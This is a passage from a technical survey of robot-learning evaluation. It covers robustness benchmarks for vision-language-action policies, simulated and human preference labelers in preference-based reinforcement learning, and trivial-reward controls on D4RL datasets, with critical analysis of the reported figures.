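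In other tests, they removed the bottle of salad dressing named in the instruction, and the arm grasped at the empty spot. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. This is good evidence that the policy had tied the movement to a location, but weaker evidence of incompetence, because the training demonstrations always ended in a grasp and never showed how to respond to an impossible request.

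### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the same tasks in seven ways to make 10,030 test tasks. They changed the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the object layout. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models in their main comparison. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that also takes input from a camera on the robot's wrist.

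| Model | Original | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
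| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Changes to camera position and starting pose reduced success the most. A wrist camera raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with a moved outside camera from 16.8% to 59.7%. A policy can rely heavily on the wrist camera. Three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time when the outside image was completely black, which also explains why lighting changes reduced their success so little.

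Changes also combine badly. Suppose that two changes act independently, so that each removes a fixed share of the successes. With OpenVLA-OFT's figures for camera and noise, the expected success rate under both would be

$$\frac{0.597 \times 0.767}{0.971} \approx 0.47.$$

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes over 2,000 trials and found that performance was consistently worse than it would have been if the effects of the two changes were independent. A benchmark that changes one thing at a time is good for finding the causes of failures, but it will probably overstate how well a policy performs when the light, the camera and the table are all different.

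### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less on average than any other change except a new background. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were ignoring the instruction, so they deleted it. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object tasks and clearly worse only on the Long ones. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the success condition to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

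The training data can explain this without any defect in the network. If each training scene appears with only one instruction $l$, the observation $o$ already determines the task, and a policy of the form

$$\pi(a \mid o, l) = \pi(a \mid o)$$

fits the demonstrations as well as one that reads. To test whether a policy follows instructions, a benchmark has to include scenes in which two instructions call for different actions, and preferably the same should be true of the demonstrations. Deleting the instruction is a cheap control that any language-based benchmark could run, much like replacing a learned reward with zero.

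### How large is a fair change?

Which changes seem most harmful depends on how large the experimenter makes them. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied 14 kinds of change to 20 simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained five models on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task, generated by a planning program, and tested each kind of change over 25 episodes. Success rates fell by 30–50% across single changes and by more than 75% when several changes occurred together. Distracting objects and changes to the target object's colour and the lighting were the most harmful, whereas in LIBERO-Plus the most harmful changes were to the camera and the arm's starting pose.

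The starting pose is not among the Colosseum's 14 factors. The Colosseum shifts each camera by at most 0.1 units in any direction and turns it by at most 0.05 per angle, which is about 3 degrees if the unit is radians. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees and up to twice as far away. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but the larger camera moves seem more than modest. The two benchmarks also tested different models, so the size of the change probably doesn't fully explain the difference in their results.

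The same problem arises with object position. π0 succeeds 70% of the time under LIBERO-Plus's Layout changes, which mix extra objects with moved targets, but fails completely in LIBERO-PRO when objects are moved far enough. Both results may be right. Plotting success against the size of the change, as LIBERO-PRO does for displacement, is more useful than reporting a single score because readers can look up the size that matters to them. It also helps to know whether the drop in simulation at a given size occurs on hardware. Pumacay and colleagues recreated four tasks with 3D-printed objects and found a reasonable correlation between simulated and real results ($R^2 = 0.614$).

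Benchmark designers also have to choose whether to report the score after a change or the loss it causes. The Colosseum ranks models by percentage change, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robustness benchmark for VLAs, likewise measures changes relative to each policy's unperturbed performance. This removes differences in general ability but can mislead. In LIBERO-Plus, image noise reduces π0-fast's successes by 11% and OpenVLA-OFT's by 21%, so π0-fast looks more robust, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeds more often both with and without noise. A policy that always fails would lose nothing. Reporting success rates both with and without the change avoids this problem.

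### Training on the changes

The most obvious remedy is to train on more varied demonstrations. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful episodes with altered scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on them. Its overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it reached only 30.3%. The 37-point gain with a moved camera is over the model they started from, although they describe it as a lead over the next best model. The lead over that model, π0-fast, is about 28 points.

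This is an improvement for anyone who needs a robot to keep working after its camera is knocked out of position. It is less convincing as a measure of generalisation, because the test changes now resemble the training changes, which was the original complaint about LIBERO. A stricter design would leave one or two kinds of change out of training and score the policy on those.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen further. The best of the original models in 2025 succeeded on 69.6% of the tasks overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy, fine-tuned on the official demonstrations, that succeeds on 87.8% overall, 2.1 points more than π0.5, and on 96.2% of the tasks with a new starting pose. The 2025 collapse therefore no longer reflects the state of the art, although moved viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

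Small differences at the top deserve caution, since not everyone runs the same test. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus, 1,506 tasks with one attempt each. At a success rate of 86%, the sampling error alone is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{1506}} \approx 0.018,$$

or nearly two percentage points either way, so a 2.1-point lead between two separately sampled policies could be luck. The experimenters reduce this problem by giving every policy that they run themselves the same tasks and counting where the outcomes differ. With a moved camera, one version of their method solved 71 tasks that its baseline failed and failed 9 that the baseline solved, which is hard to put down to chance.

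### From copying a movement to serving a purpose

All these tests change the scene but keep the task recognisable. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a robot watch a video of a person and do the equivalent in its own scene. Its four levels differ in how much of the demonstration the robot can still copy. At L0, replaying the demonstrated motion would work. The table uses a person making tea with a tea bag as its example, and gives human-judged success rates on real robots for similar tasks.

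| Level | The robot's scene | Average of four policies | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same objects in the same places | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| L1 | The same objects, rearranged | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves in place of the tea bag | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| L3 | Only matcha powder, which the robot has to mix instead of steep | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The policies receive no information about the level of each test. The human judges, who don't know the level either, compare two anonymous attempts with the original video. The accompanying dataset has more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot episodes across more than 50 tasks. Before the tests in the table, each policy trained on up to 45 other tasks and then on 10 demonstrations of each new task.

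Performance drops from 0.39 to 0.29 at L3, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that it "collapses". About two thirds of the drop comes from XSkill, a method that learns skills shared by people and robots. The other three policies together drop from 0.33 to 0.29. Each policy's figure at each level comes from about 75 trials (five tasks, five attempts and three amounts of earlier training), so differences of a few points mean little. XSkill's drop from 0.56 to 0.29 is too large to attribute to the small number of trials. Plausibly, only a policy that does reasonably well at the lower levels can drop much at L3.

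L3 also requires less invention than its description implies. The policies received the same amount of supervision at every level, and each task has one fixed substitution per level, so they had apparently been trained with the replacement. Without demonstrations of the new tasks, the best success rate in simulation was 0.13, averaged over all levels, although XSkill reached 0.29 on real robots. Inferring an unfamiliar task from a video therefore currently seems to be a bigger obstacle than going from L2 to L3.

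### Do a few demonstrations determine the goal?

A general objection to transfer tests is that they score the learner against one interpretation of the demonstrations when several are possible. Suppose that a robot watches a person push a red square block from the bottom right corner to the top left. The goal could be to move that particular block, to move red things or to move squares, and the destination could be the top left corner or whichever corner is opposite the start. More demonstrations from the same starting state would not rule out any of these interpretations, because the block would be red and square and start in the same corner every time.

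If the test then presents a blue circle in another corner, the learner may fail even if it learned well, because it guessed differently from the designers. The diagnostic task InitShift is the extreme case, because its demonstrations leave out what the learner needs to know.

Toyer and colleagues require that a human observer be able to infer the goal from a handful of demonstrations, accurately enough to solve the test variants. They arranged the demonstration scenes to exclude obvious misreadings, such as thinking that colour matters when it doesn't. They also left out variants that would make a task ambiguous. MoveToCorner has no Layout variant because, if the block started elsewhere, nobody could tell whether it should go to the top left or to the opposite side. MatchRegions never has more than one goal region, so it is clear which one to fill.

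This is a good rule for a benchmark, but it changes what the score measures. People resolve the remaining ambiguity with assumptions that are not in the recordings, for example that a person sorting blocks cares about their colour and not their exact coordinates. An algorithm trained from scratch on ten recordings lacks those assumptions. Its failure shows that it lacks something people have, which could be a better learning rule or more experience of the world. Toyer and colleagues expect success to require extra information, such as data from other tasks. They also concede that an imitation learner can't ask the demonstrator what was meant.

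A written instruction can supply some of the information missing from the demonstrations. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) provides a grid world called BabyAI-XGen, in which the instruction names the goal and the experimenter can reserve certain combinations of colour and shape for the test. It needs no physics engine, so it takes little compute to run. But the LIBERO results suggest that a policy may ignore the instruction unless the training scenes make it necessary.

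The designers who judged the tasks to be clear had recorded the demonstrations themselves, and Toyer and colleagues report no experiment in which outsiders try to infer the goals. Such an experiment would be easy to run in MAGICAL because people can control the robot from a keyboard. A benchmark builder could show five newcomers a task's demonstrations, have them play the test variants without further explanation, and score them with the same function as the algorithms. The newcomers' average score would be a fairer upper reference than 1. If they pursued different goals in the same variant, that variant would need a clearer demonstration or should be left out.

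## Supplying preference labels: simulated teachers and real people

In most published experiments on preference learning, a program rather than a person compares the clips. This simulated teacher adds up the ground-truth reward in each clip and labels the clip with the larger sum as preferred.

The main reason is labour. When an agent learns online, the clips come from its own recent behaviour, so every run needs new labels. In the original experiments with *B-Pref*, a single run on a robot-arm task could use 20,000 labels. In Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment, a person spent about four seconds on each comparison. At that rate, 20,000 labels take 22 hours, and ten runs of one method on one task take more than five working weeks.

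However, a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes makes preference learning look easier than it is. People misread clips, press the wrong key or remember only the ending. *B-Pref* builds five such habits into its simulated teacher, and the experimenter can adjust each one.

### The teacher algorithm, line by line

The teacher receives two segments of $H$ steps each. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be their sums of ground-truth reward. The algorithm has four steps:

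1. If both sums are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher skips the pair and the learner gets no label. A person might do the same when neither clip shows anything worth judging.
2. If the sums differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the teacher calls a tie.
3. Otherwise the teacher picks a winner at random, with odds that favour the segment it considers better.
4. With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reports the opposite of its choice.

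For the third step, the probability of picking the first segment is

$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (G_0 - G_1)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^i_t .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions, a rationality constant $\beta$ and a discount $\gamma$ that makes early steps count for less.

If $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ is 2 and $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ is 0.5, the teacher skips a pair with sums of 1.5 and 0.3 and labels a pair with sums of 10 and 9.7 a tie. A pair with sums of 10 and 9 goes on to the third step. With $\beta = 1$ and no discount, the teacher picks the better segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. This probability rises to 95% with $\beta = 3$ and falls to 50% with $\beta = 0$.

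The units of the reward affect how often the teacher errs. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the sums become 100 and 90, and the same teacher errs about once in 22,000 such pairs. Anyone who uses this setting should therefore report the share of labels that the teacher got wrong on each task.

The discount models a short-sighted rater. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps, the first step has a weight of $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so a segment that earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards is ranked below one that earns only 0.5 at the last step. The effect is stronger in longer segments. In the 50-step segments that *B-Pref* uses for its walking tasks, the first step has a weight of 0.006 and the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight.

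Mistakes lower the chance of a correct label further. With $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the pair with sums of 10 and 9 gets the right label with probability $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.1 \approx 0.68$. A low $\beta$ mostly causes errors on close pairs, which the learner's Bradley-Terry model accounts for. A positive $\epsilon$ flips labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones, and the model assigns almost no probability to errors on obvious pairs.

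The suite has six standard teachers. Oracle makes no errors, and each of the others differs from it in one setting:

| Teacher | Setting changed from Oracle |
|---|---|
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ instead of unlimited |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ above 0 |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ above 0 |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average return per segment, so they rise as the agent improves. If the policy averages a return of 400 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment averages 20 and both thresholds are 2. When the policy's average return reaches 800, they are 4, so the Skip teacher rejects some pairs it would have judged earlier.

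Three details can cause problems for a user who implements the algorithm as printed. First, the appendix lists the Mistake teacher with $\epsilon = 0$, which would make it identical to Oracle, so the main text's value of 0.1 is almost certainly correct. Second, a skip threshold of 0 is harmless only if rewards are never negative. On the Parabola diagnostic task, where the reward is minus a squared distance, even Oracle would skip nearly every pair. Third, under the formula for a perfect teacher, the second segment wins every exact tie. On Branching, where nearly all episodes receive no reward, most labels would then be arbitrary. *B-Pref* avoids this last problem on its own tasks by using rewards that vary from step to step.

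### PEBBLE and PrefPPO with six teachers

The 2021 experiment with these teachers covered four simulated tasks: walking on two legs (Walker), walking on four (Quadruped), pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a hole. It compared two methods, with ten runs per setting. One of them, PrefPPO, is Christiano and colleagues' DRLHP method with a newer policy-training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discards experience once the policy has changed.

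PEBBLE changes the procedure in two ways. The agent first seeks out unfamiliar states before it asks for any labels, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It then trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, and recalculates the rewards for all of it whenever the reward model changes. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters gave PrefPPO the same kind of exploration phase.

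PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest margin on the robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are never wrong, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle, probably because Oracle picks a clear winner however small the difference, which leads the reward model to exaggerate differences that hardly matter.

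*B-Pref* scores the walking tasks by dividing the learner's return by the return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{R_{\text{preferences}}}{R_{\text{true reward}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the labels were as useful as the reward itself. The reference is sensible because a task that is hard for any reinforcement learning algorithm lowers both the learner's return and the reference agent's. But the formula does not subtract a random policy's return, so these scores can't be compared with those on the usual scale. If a random policy earns 20 and the reference agent earns 220, the random policy scores 0.09 instead of 0. The ratio also makes no sense for negative returns, because a learner at −200 would score 2 against a reference at −100. For the arm tasks, the experimenters used success rates instead.

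### Which pairs to ask about

The simplest way to choose pairs for labeling is at random, but an experimenter can get by with fewer labels by choosing them carefully. Disagreement sampling trains several reward models and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Entropy sampling uses one model and picks the pairs for which its predicted preference probabilities are closest to even. Coverage sampling picks pairs that differ from one another as much as possible.

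On Quadruped, disagreement and entropy sampling led to higher returns than random sampling, while coverage sampling took longer and did not improve returns. The Equal teacher labeled uncertain pairs as ties more often, but the agents still learned more from them. Changing how many labels the agent received early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

These results may not carry over to people, because the pairs that a model finds uncertain may be ones that people cannot tell apart, whereas Oracle can always separate them. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tried the same idea with 100 crowdworker labels per sampling method. Disagreement sampling raised the normalised score from 47 to 64 on an AntMaze task and from 43 to 63 on a Hopper task. Entropy sampling helped on AntMaze but barely on Hopper. With three seeds per setting, this is modest evidence, but it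 suggests that people can compare such pairs well enough for disagreement sampling to be worthwhile.

### How much harm wrong labels do

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with most of the standard teachers and with a version of Mistake that errs more often. The table gives returns for the walking tasks (maximum 1,000) and success rates in percent for the arm tasks.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
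|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100 | 48 |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

Results in the first four rows vary a lot between runs, especially on Hammer, so most of the differences among them mean little. The drop in the last row is much larger, although those agents apparently received two to four times as many labels. Short-sightedness does little harm, perhaps because the end of a walking clip looks much like the beginning.

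Cheng and colleagues, citing *B-Pref*, write that even a 10% error rate can dramatically degrade performance. The effect was milder on two tasks in their own runs, where PEBBLE still reached 749 on Walker and 93% on Button Press with 10% of labels wrong.

Their method, RIME, builds on PEBBLE and tries to detect the wrong labels. It relies on the observation that neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label that the reward model finds very surprising is suspect. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. The program keeps the label if

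$$-\ln p < -\ln \rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t s,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among trusted labels in the previous update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the left-hand side across labels, and $\beta_t$ (unrelated to the teacher's $\beta$) falls from 3 to 1 during training. If $\rho = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, the limit starts at 3.2 and falls to 2.2. A label with $p = 0.05$ has a loss of 3.0, so the program would keep it at first and discard it later. If $p$ is below 0.001, the program reverses the label and uses it. RIME also trains the reward model during the exploratory start, so that its early judgments are not arbitrary.

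With 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 741 on Walker, 301 on Quadruped, 80% on Button Press and 59% on Hammer, far above PEBBLE. Label smoothing, which softens every label slightly to allow for errors, did not help. Still, RIME doesn't remove the cost of wrong labels, as its results with a fixed number of labels show:

| Wrong labels | Walker (500 labels) | Quadruped (2,000) | Button Press (10,000) | Hammer (20,000) |
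|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 909 | 484 | 99.9 | 46.5 |
| 20% | 806 | 400 | 92.2 | 41.2 |
| 30% | 493 | 117 | 38.8 | 1.8 |

The scores of 741, 301 and 80% came from twice as many labels as the table's 30% row. Increasing the number of labels along with the error rate can therefore make a method look more robust than it is.

Random flips are also the errors that RIME handles best. If every rater prefers an upright robot to a faster one that leans, the model will learn that preference and no label will look surprising. Conversely, a correct label for a new and unusual behaviour may look like a mistake. Cheng and colleagues themselves call for simulated errors that more closely resemble human ones.

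### Crowd labels in Uni-RLHF

Yuan and colleagues avoid collecting new labels for every run by working mainly with recorded behaviour. People label clips from existing datasets once, and every later method can train on the same labels. The collection covers 30 tasks, and its clips contain 15 million time steps. The number of judgments is far smaller because each one compares two whole clips.

The platform accepts five types of feedback:

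| Type | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Picks the better of two clips or calls a tie | Which car drives better? |
| Attribute | Compares two clips on several qualities separately | Speed, stride and human likeness of a walking robot |
| Evaluative | Rates a single clip | Good, average or bad |
| Visual | Marks the objects that matter in an image | The key and the monsters in an Atari game |
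| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments in a clip | Picking up a key and unlocking a door |

Only comparative feedback received a large test. There is less evidence for the other types, although marking key moments raised one algorithm's score from 60 to 132 in a medium-sized maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one. The platform can also collect labels while an agent trains. In one demonstration of this, a simulated walker learned front flips from 200 human answers.

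About 100 paid crowdworkers aged 18 to 45, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, supplied the labels. They received a description of each task and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The organisers mixed in some pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked labels during the work and rewrote instructions that people had misunderstood.

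On a driving task with a left turn across an intersection, the examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. That figure is high partly because the filter selects labels by their agreement with experts. It also comes from a single task and may not hold for the other 29.

Yuan and colleagues then trained policies on three rewards: the programmed one, one learned from scripted labels and one learned from crowd labels. The table gives average normalised scores on D4RL for one policy-training algorithm (implicit Q-learning, or IQL) and a simple reward network, with three seeds.

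| Tasks | Programmed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine running and hopping datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Six AntMaze datasets | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine robot-hand datasets | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Crowd labels come close to scripted ones here, except with the robot hand. But other choices in the set-up can matter more than who gave the labels. With a different policy-training algorithm, TD3BC, and the same simple network as the reward model, policies scored 52 on the running and hopping datasets with crowd labels and 75 with scripted ones. With a transformer as the reward model, they scored 72 with crowd labels and 63 with scripted ones, so a paper that tried only one combination could have favored either source.

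With 2,000 labelled pairs per game, crowd labels led to higher average scores than scripted labels on all five Atari games tested. The difference was small compared with the spread between seeds on Boxing, Enduro and Pong. It was large on Breakout, where crowd labels led to a score of 33.5 and scripted labels to 3.0, perhaps because few short clips contain a scored point. A person can still judge between two clips that a points-counting program scores equally, by seeing in which one the player is about to miss the ball. The programmed reward reached 79.9 on Breakout, so crowd labels did not match it there, although Yuan and colleagues describe their Atari results as comparable to it.

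The driving tasks are the most interesting because success is measured separately from the training reward. The programmed reward combined distance travelled, penalties for collisions and lane changes, and several other terms that the designers had tuned by hand. Cars trained on crowd labels succeeded about as often overall as cars trained on the programmed reward (71% against 70%), with better results on the left turn (70% against 53%) and worse results on the other two tasks. In one recorded left turn, the car trained on the programmed reward ran into a vehicle ahead, while the one trained on crowd labels waited for it. Crowd labels therefore look useful where a good reward is hard to write down, though three seeds and three scenarios are too few to establish a general rule.

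### When people and programs disagree

Kim and colleagues (2023) collected both human and scripted labels for some D4RL tasks in their Preference Transformer study. Yuan and colleagues report that the two kinds of label disagreed at a high rate, though they give no figure, and conclude that synthetic labels may be misleading.

The consequences are visible on one of these datasets, hopper-medium-replay, which records the robot at various stages of learning. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Kim and colleagues' human labels for this dataset because every baseline had failed with scripted labels, even in large quantities. Yuan and colleagues' results only partly agree. With IQL and the simple network, the score was 87 with crowd labels and 70 with scripted labels, but with the transformer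 it was 23 with crowd labels and 64 with scripted labels.

Cheng and colleagues had five students with no background in robotics compare clips of a hopping robot. The students knew only that the robot should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the backflip, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A robot trained on these labels with RIME still did several backflips in a row, while one trained with PEBBLE did much worse.

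Flipping 40% of the labels at random would probably have ruined the training, since RIME did badly on Walker with 30% flipped and five times as many labels. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the students' errors fell mostly on pairs that were hard to tell apart, where a wrong answer does little harm. In some cases the students may also have been right and the written reward wrong. The disagreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

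### Small human datasets in recent work

Scripted labels are still normal in 2026. Luu and colleagues use them for seven of their eight simulated tasks and describe this as common practice. Each task gets 10 labels, which their method spreads to thousands of unlabelled pairs by using a network trained on videos of human activities to compare clips. They use human labels for the eighth task and for two tests on a real robot arm, where a person gave 5 labels for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. Their method lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 for the same training without the extra pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

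Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, make more use of human labels, which they take from earlier studies. They train on 100 to 500 pairs per dataset, with 0, 10, 20 or 40% of the labels flipped. Their method summarises all the preferred clips together and rewards behaviour that resembles the summary, so a single wrong pair has less influence.

In this design, "0%" means that the experimenters added no errors, although the people may have made some. Rajaram and colleagues cite a 25% disagreement rate between raters, a figure from research on language models. If two raters err independently at the same rate $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a disagreement of 25% implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Flipping 10% of such labels would raise the error rate to

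$$0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.22,$$

and flipping 40% would raise it to 43%, which is close to guessing.

Their results also show how noisy such tests are. On hopper-medium-replay, the Preference Transformer scored 74 with no labels flipped, 86 with 10% flipped, 50 with 20% and 59 with 40%, averaged over eight seeds. More errors are unlikely to have helped, so the variation must be largely chance. On walker2d-medium-expert, its score stayed near 109 with 20% of labels flipped, even though the correlation between learned and true reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11. Such a dataset is a poor test of robustness, because good behaviour there barely depends on the labels. The study leaves out AntMaze because of a critical bug that An and colleagues reported in 2023, which is worth checking before using those tasks.

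| Study | Who gave the labels | Human labels per task |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Mostly contractors | 700 to 5,500 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024, Atari tasks | Crowdworkers | 2,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024, backflip | Five students | 100 |
| Rajaram and colleagues, 2025 | Raters from two earlier studies | 100 to 500 |
| Luu and colleagues, 2026, real robot | One person | 5 or 10 |

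These studies are too few to establish a trend, and using few labels is partly a sign of progress, since many of the methods aim to reduce the number needed. But ten labels from one person can't be used to measure how people differ, and a single unrepresentative pair makes up a tenth of the data. Experimenters who use so few labels should draw a new set for each run. If they change only the training seed, the spread between runs will understate how much the results depend on the particular pairs.

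### What each source of labels can establish

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher without errors | Whether a method recovers a known reward, and from how many labels | Whether people could give such labels |
| Simulated teacher with planted errors | Which kind and rate of error breaks a method | How often people make that error |
| Stored human labels | How methods compare on the same real judgments | Whether people can judge the new behaviour that a trained agent produces |
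| Live human labels | Whether the whole process works, including on new behaviour | Small differences between methods, because few runs are affordable |

A lab that can't afford a full human study can still check whether its simulated teacher resembles people by asking two people to label the same 200 pairs of clips from a finished run. At four seconds per pair, this would take each person about 13 minutes. If a person disagrees with the simulated teacher on 25% of the pairs, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way.

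The pattern of disagreement between the raters and the program is more useful than the rate. If they differ mainly on pairs with similar sums of reward, a finite $\beta$ describes the raters well. If they differ equally often on close and clear pairs, a positive $\epsilon$ fits better. If most disagreements vanish when the program gives more weight to the last steps, the raters are short-sighted. The laboratory can then set the simulated teacher to match the raters, combining several of these habits if necessary, and use it to run the large experiment.

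Asking three people about each pair and taking the majority reduces errors, but mainly when raters are already good. If each rater is wrong 10% of the time and they err independently, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, and the money would be better spent on clearer instructions or better-chosen clips.

If both people contradict the program's label for a pair despite a large difference in reward, the pair is worth re-examining. The programmed reward probably omits something that people care about, such as an upright posture, and no setting of $\beta$, $\gamma$ or $\epsilon$ will reproduce it.

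## Checking that the learned reward matters and is right

Even with good labels, a learned reward may have no influence on the score. The environment or the stored data may be enough for the policy to do equally well with any reward. The usual check is a trivial-reward control, in which the experimenter replaces the learned reward with zero, a constant or noise and retrains the policy. If the score hardly changes, it doesn't measure reward learning. A reward that passes this check can still be wrong in ways that appear only under strong optimisation or in a new setting.

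### D4RL with the rewards removed

Shin and colleagues ran the control on 17 of D4RL's datasets. They tried four offline algorithms and reported results for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds. They trained each policy with the true reward, a reward of zero, or a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. The table gives the returns for nine datasets. In the runner datasets, the last part of the name describes the policies that produced the data.

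| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 25% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 2.5% |
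| halfcheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 | 0% |
| hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |

The last column measures how much the true reward helps:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{true} - \text{best of the other three}}{\text{true} - \text{worst of the other three}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. For the small maze, umaze, this is $(104.4-56.5)/(104.4-49.5) = 87\%$. Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20% and kept the five datasets in the first five rows. On most of the other 12, a trivial reward did about as well as the true one.

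Comparing a learned reward with a constant one can change how we interpret a good score. On hopper-medium-replay, a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences scored 98, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. But a policy trained on a constant reward scored 108. In the small maze, the learned reward led to a score of 93.5 and the constant reward to only 13, so preference learning clearly helped there.

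Two of the five datasets are weaker choices than the others. On D4RL's normalised scale, the policies for halfcheetah-random score 2.3 out of 100 with the true reward and 1.9 with zero reward, so neither really runs. The 25% for the kitchen depends on differences lost to rounding in the table. The two mazes and flow-merge, a traffic simulation, are the convincing cases.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. The halfcheetah-expert row doesn't show this, because no reward, true or trivial, produced a return above 511.

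AWR's formula explains part of the pattern. It imitates the recorded actions, but gives each one a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R_{s,a} - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R_{s,a}$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ is a constant. With zero reward every weight is 1, and AWR becomes behavioural cloning. A constant reward has the same effect if all episodes are equally long. But suppose that the reward is 1 per step and two recorded attempts continue from the same state for 100 and 50 steps. Then $V$ is 75, and with $\beta = 25$ the weights are $e^{1}$ and $e^{-1}$, so the longer attempt counts 7.4 times as much.

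A hopping robot must not fall, so its longer attempts are usually better. The constant reward beat zero on all five Hopper datasets, where a fall ends the episode, but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where every episode has the same length. This looks like termination bias again, this time from stored data.

Shin and colleagues also proposed new tasks whose goals differ from anything in the data. In one, a robot must circle an open maze counter-clockwise, but the recordings only show it travelling between random points, so the algorithm has to join pieces of different recordings into a full circle. Another maze task adds a region that the robot should avoid on its way to the goal. In a third, the learner must balance the CartPole pole or spin it in a chosen direction, using 1,000 random episodes that each last 200 steps even if the pole falls.

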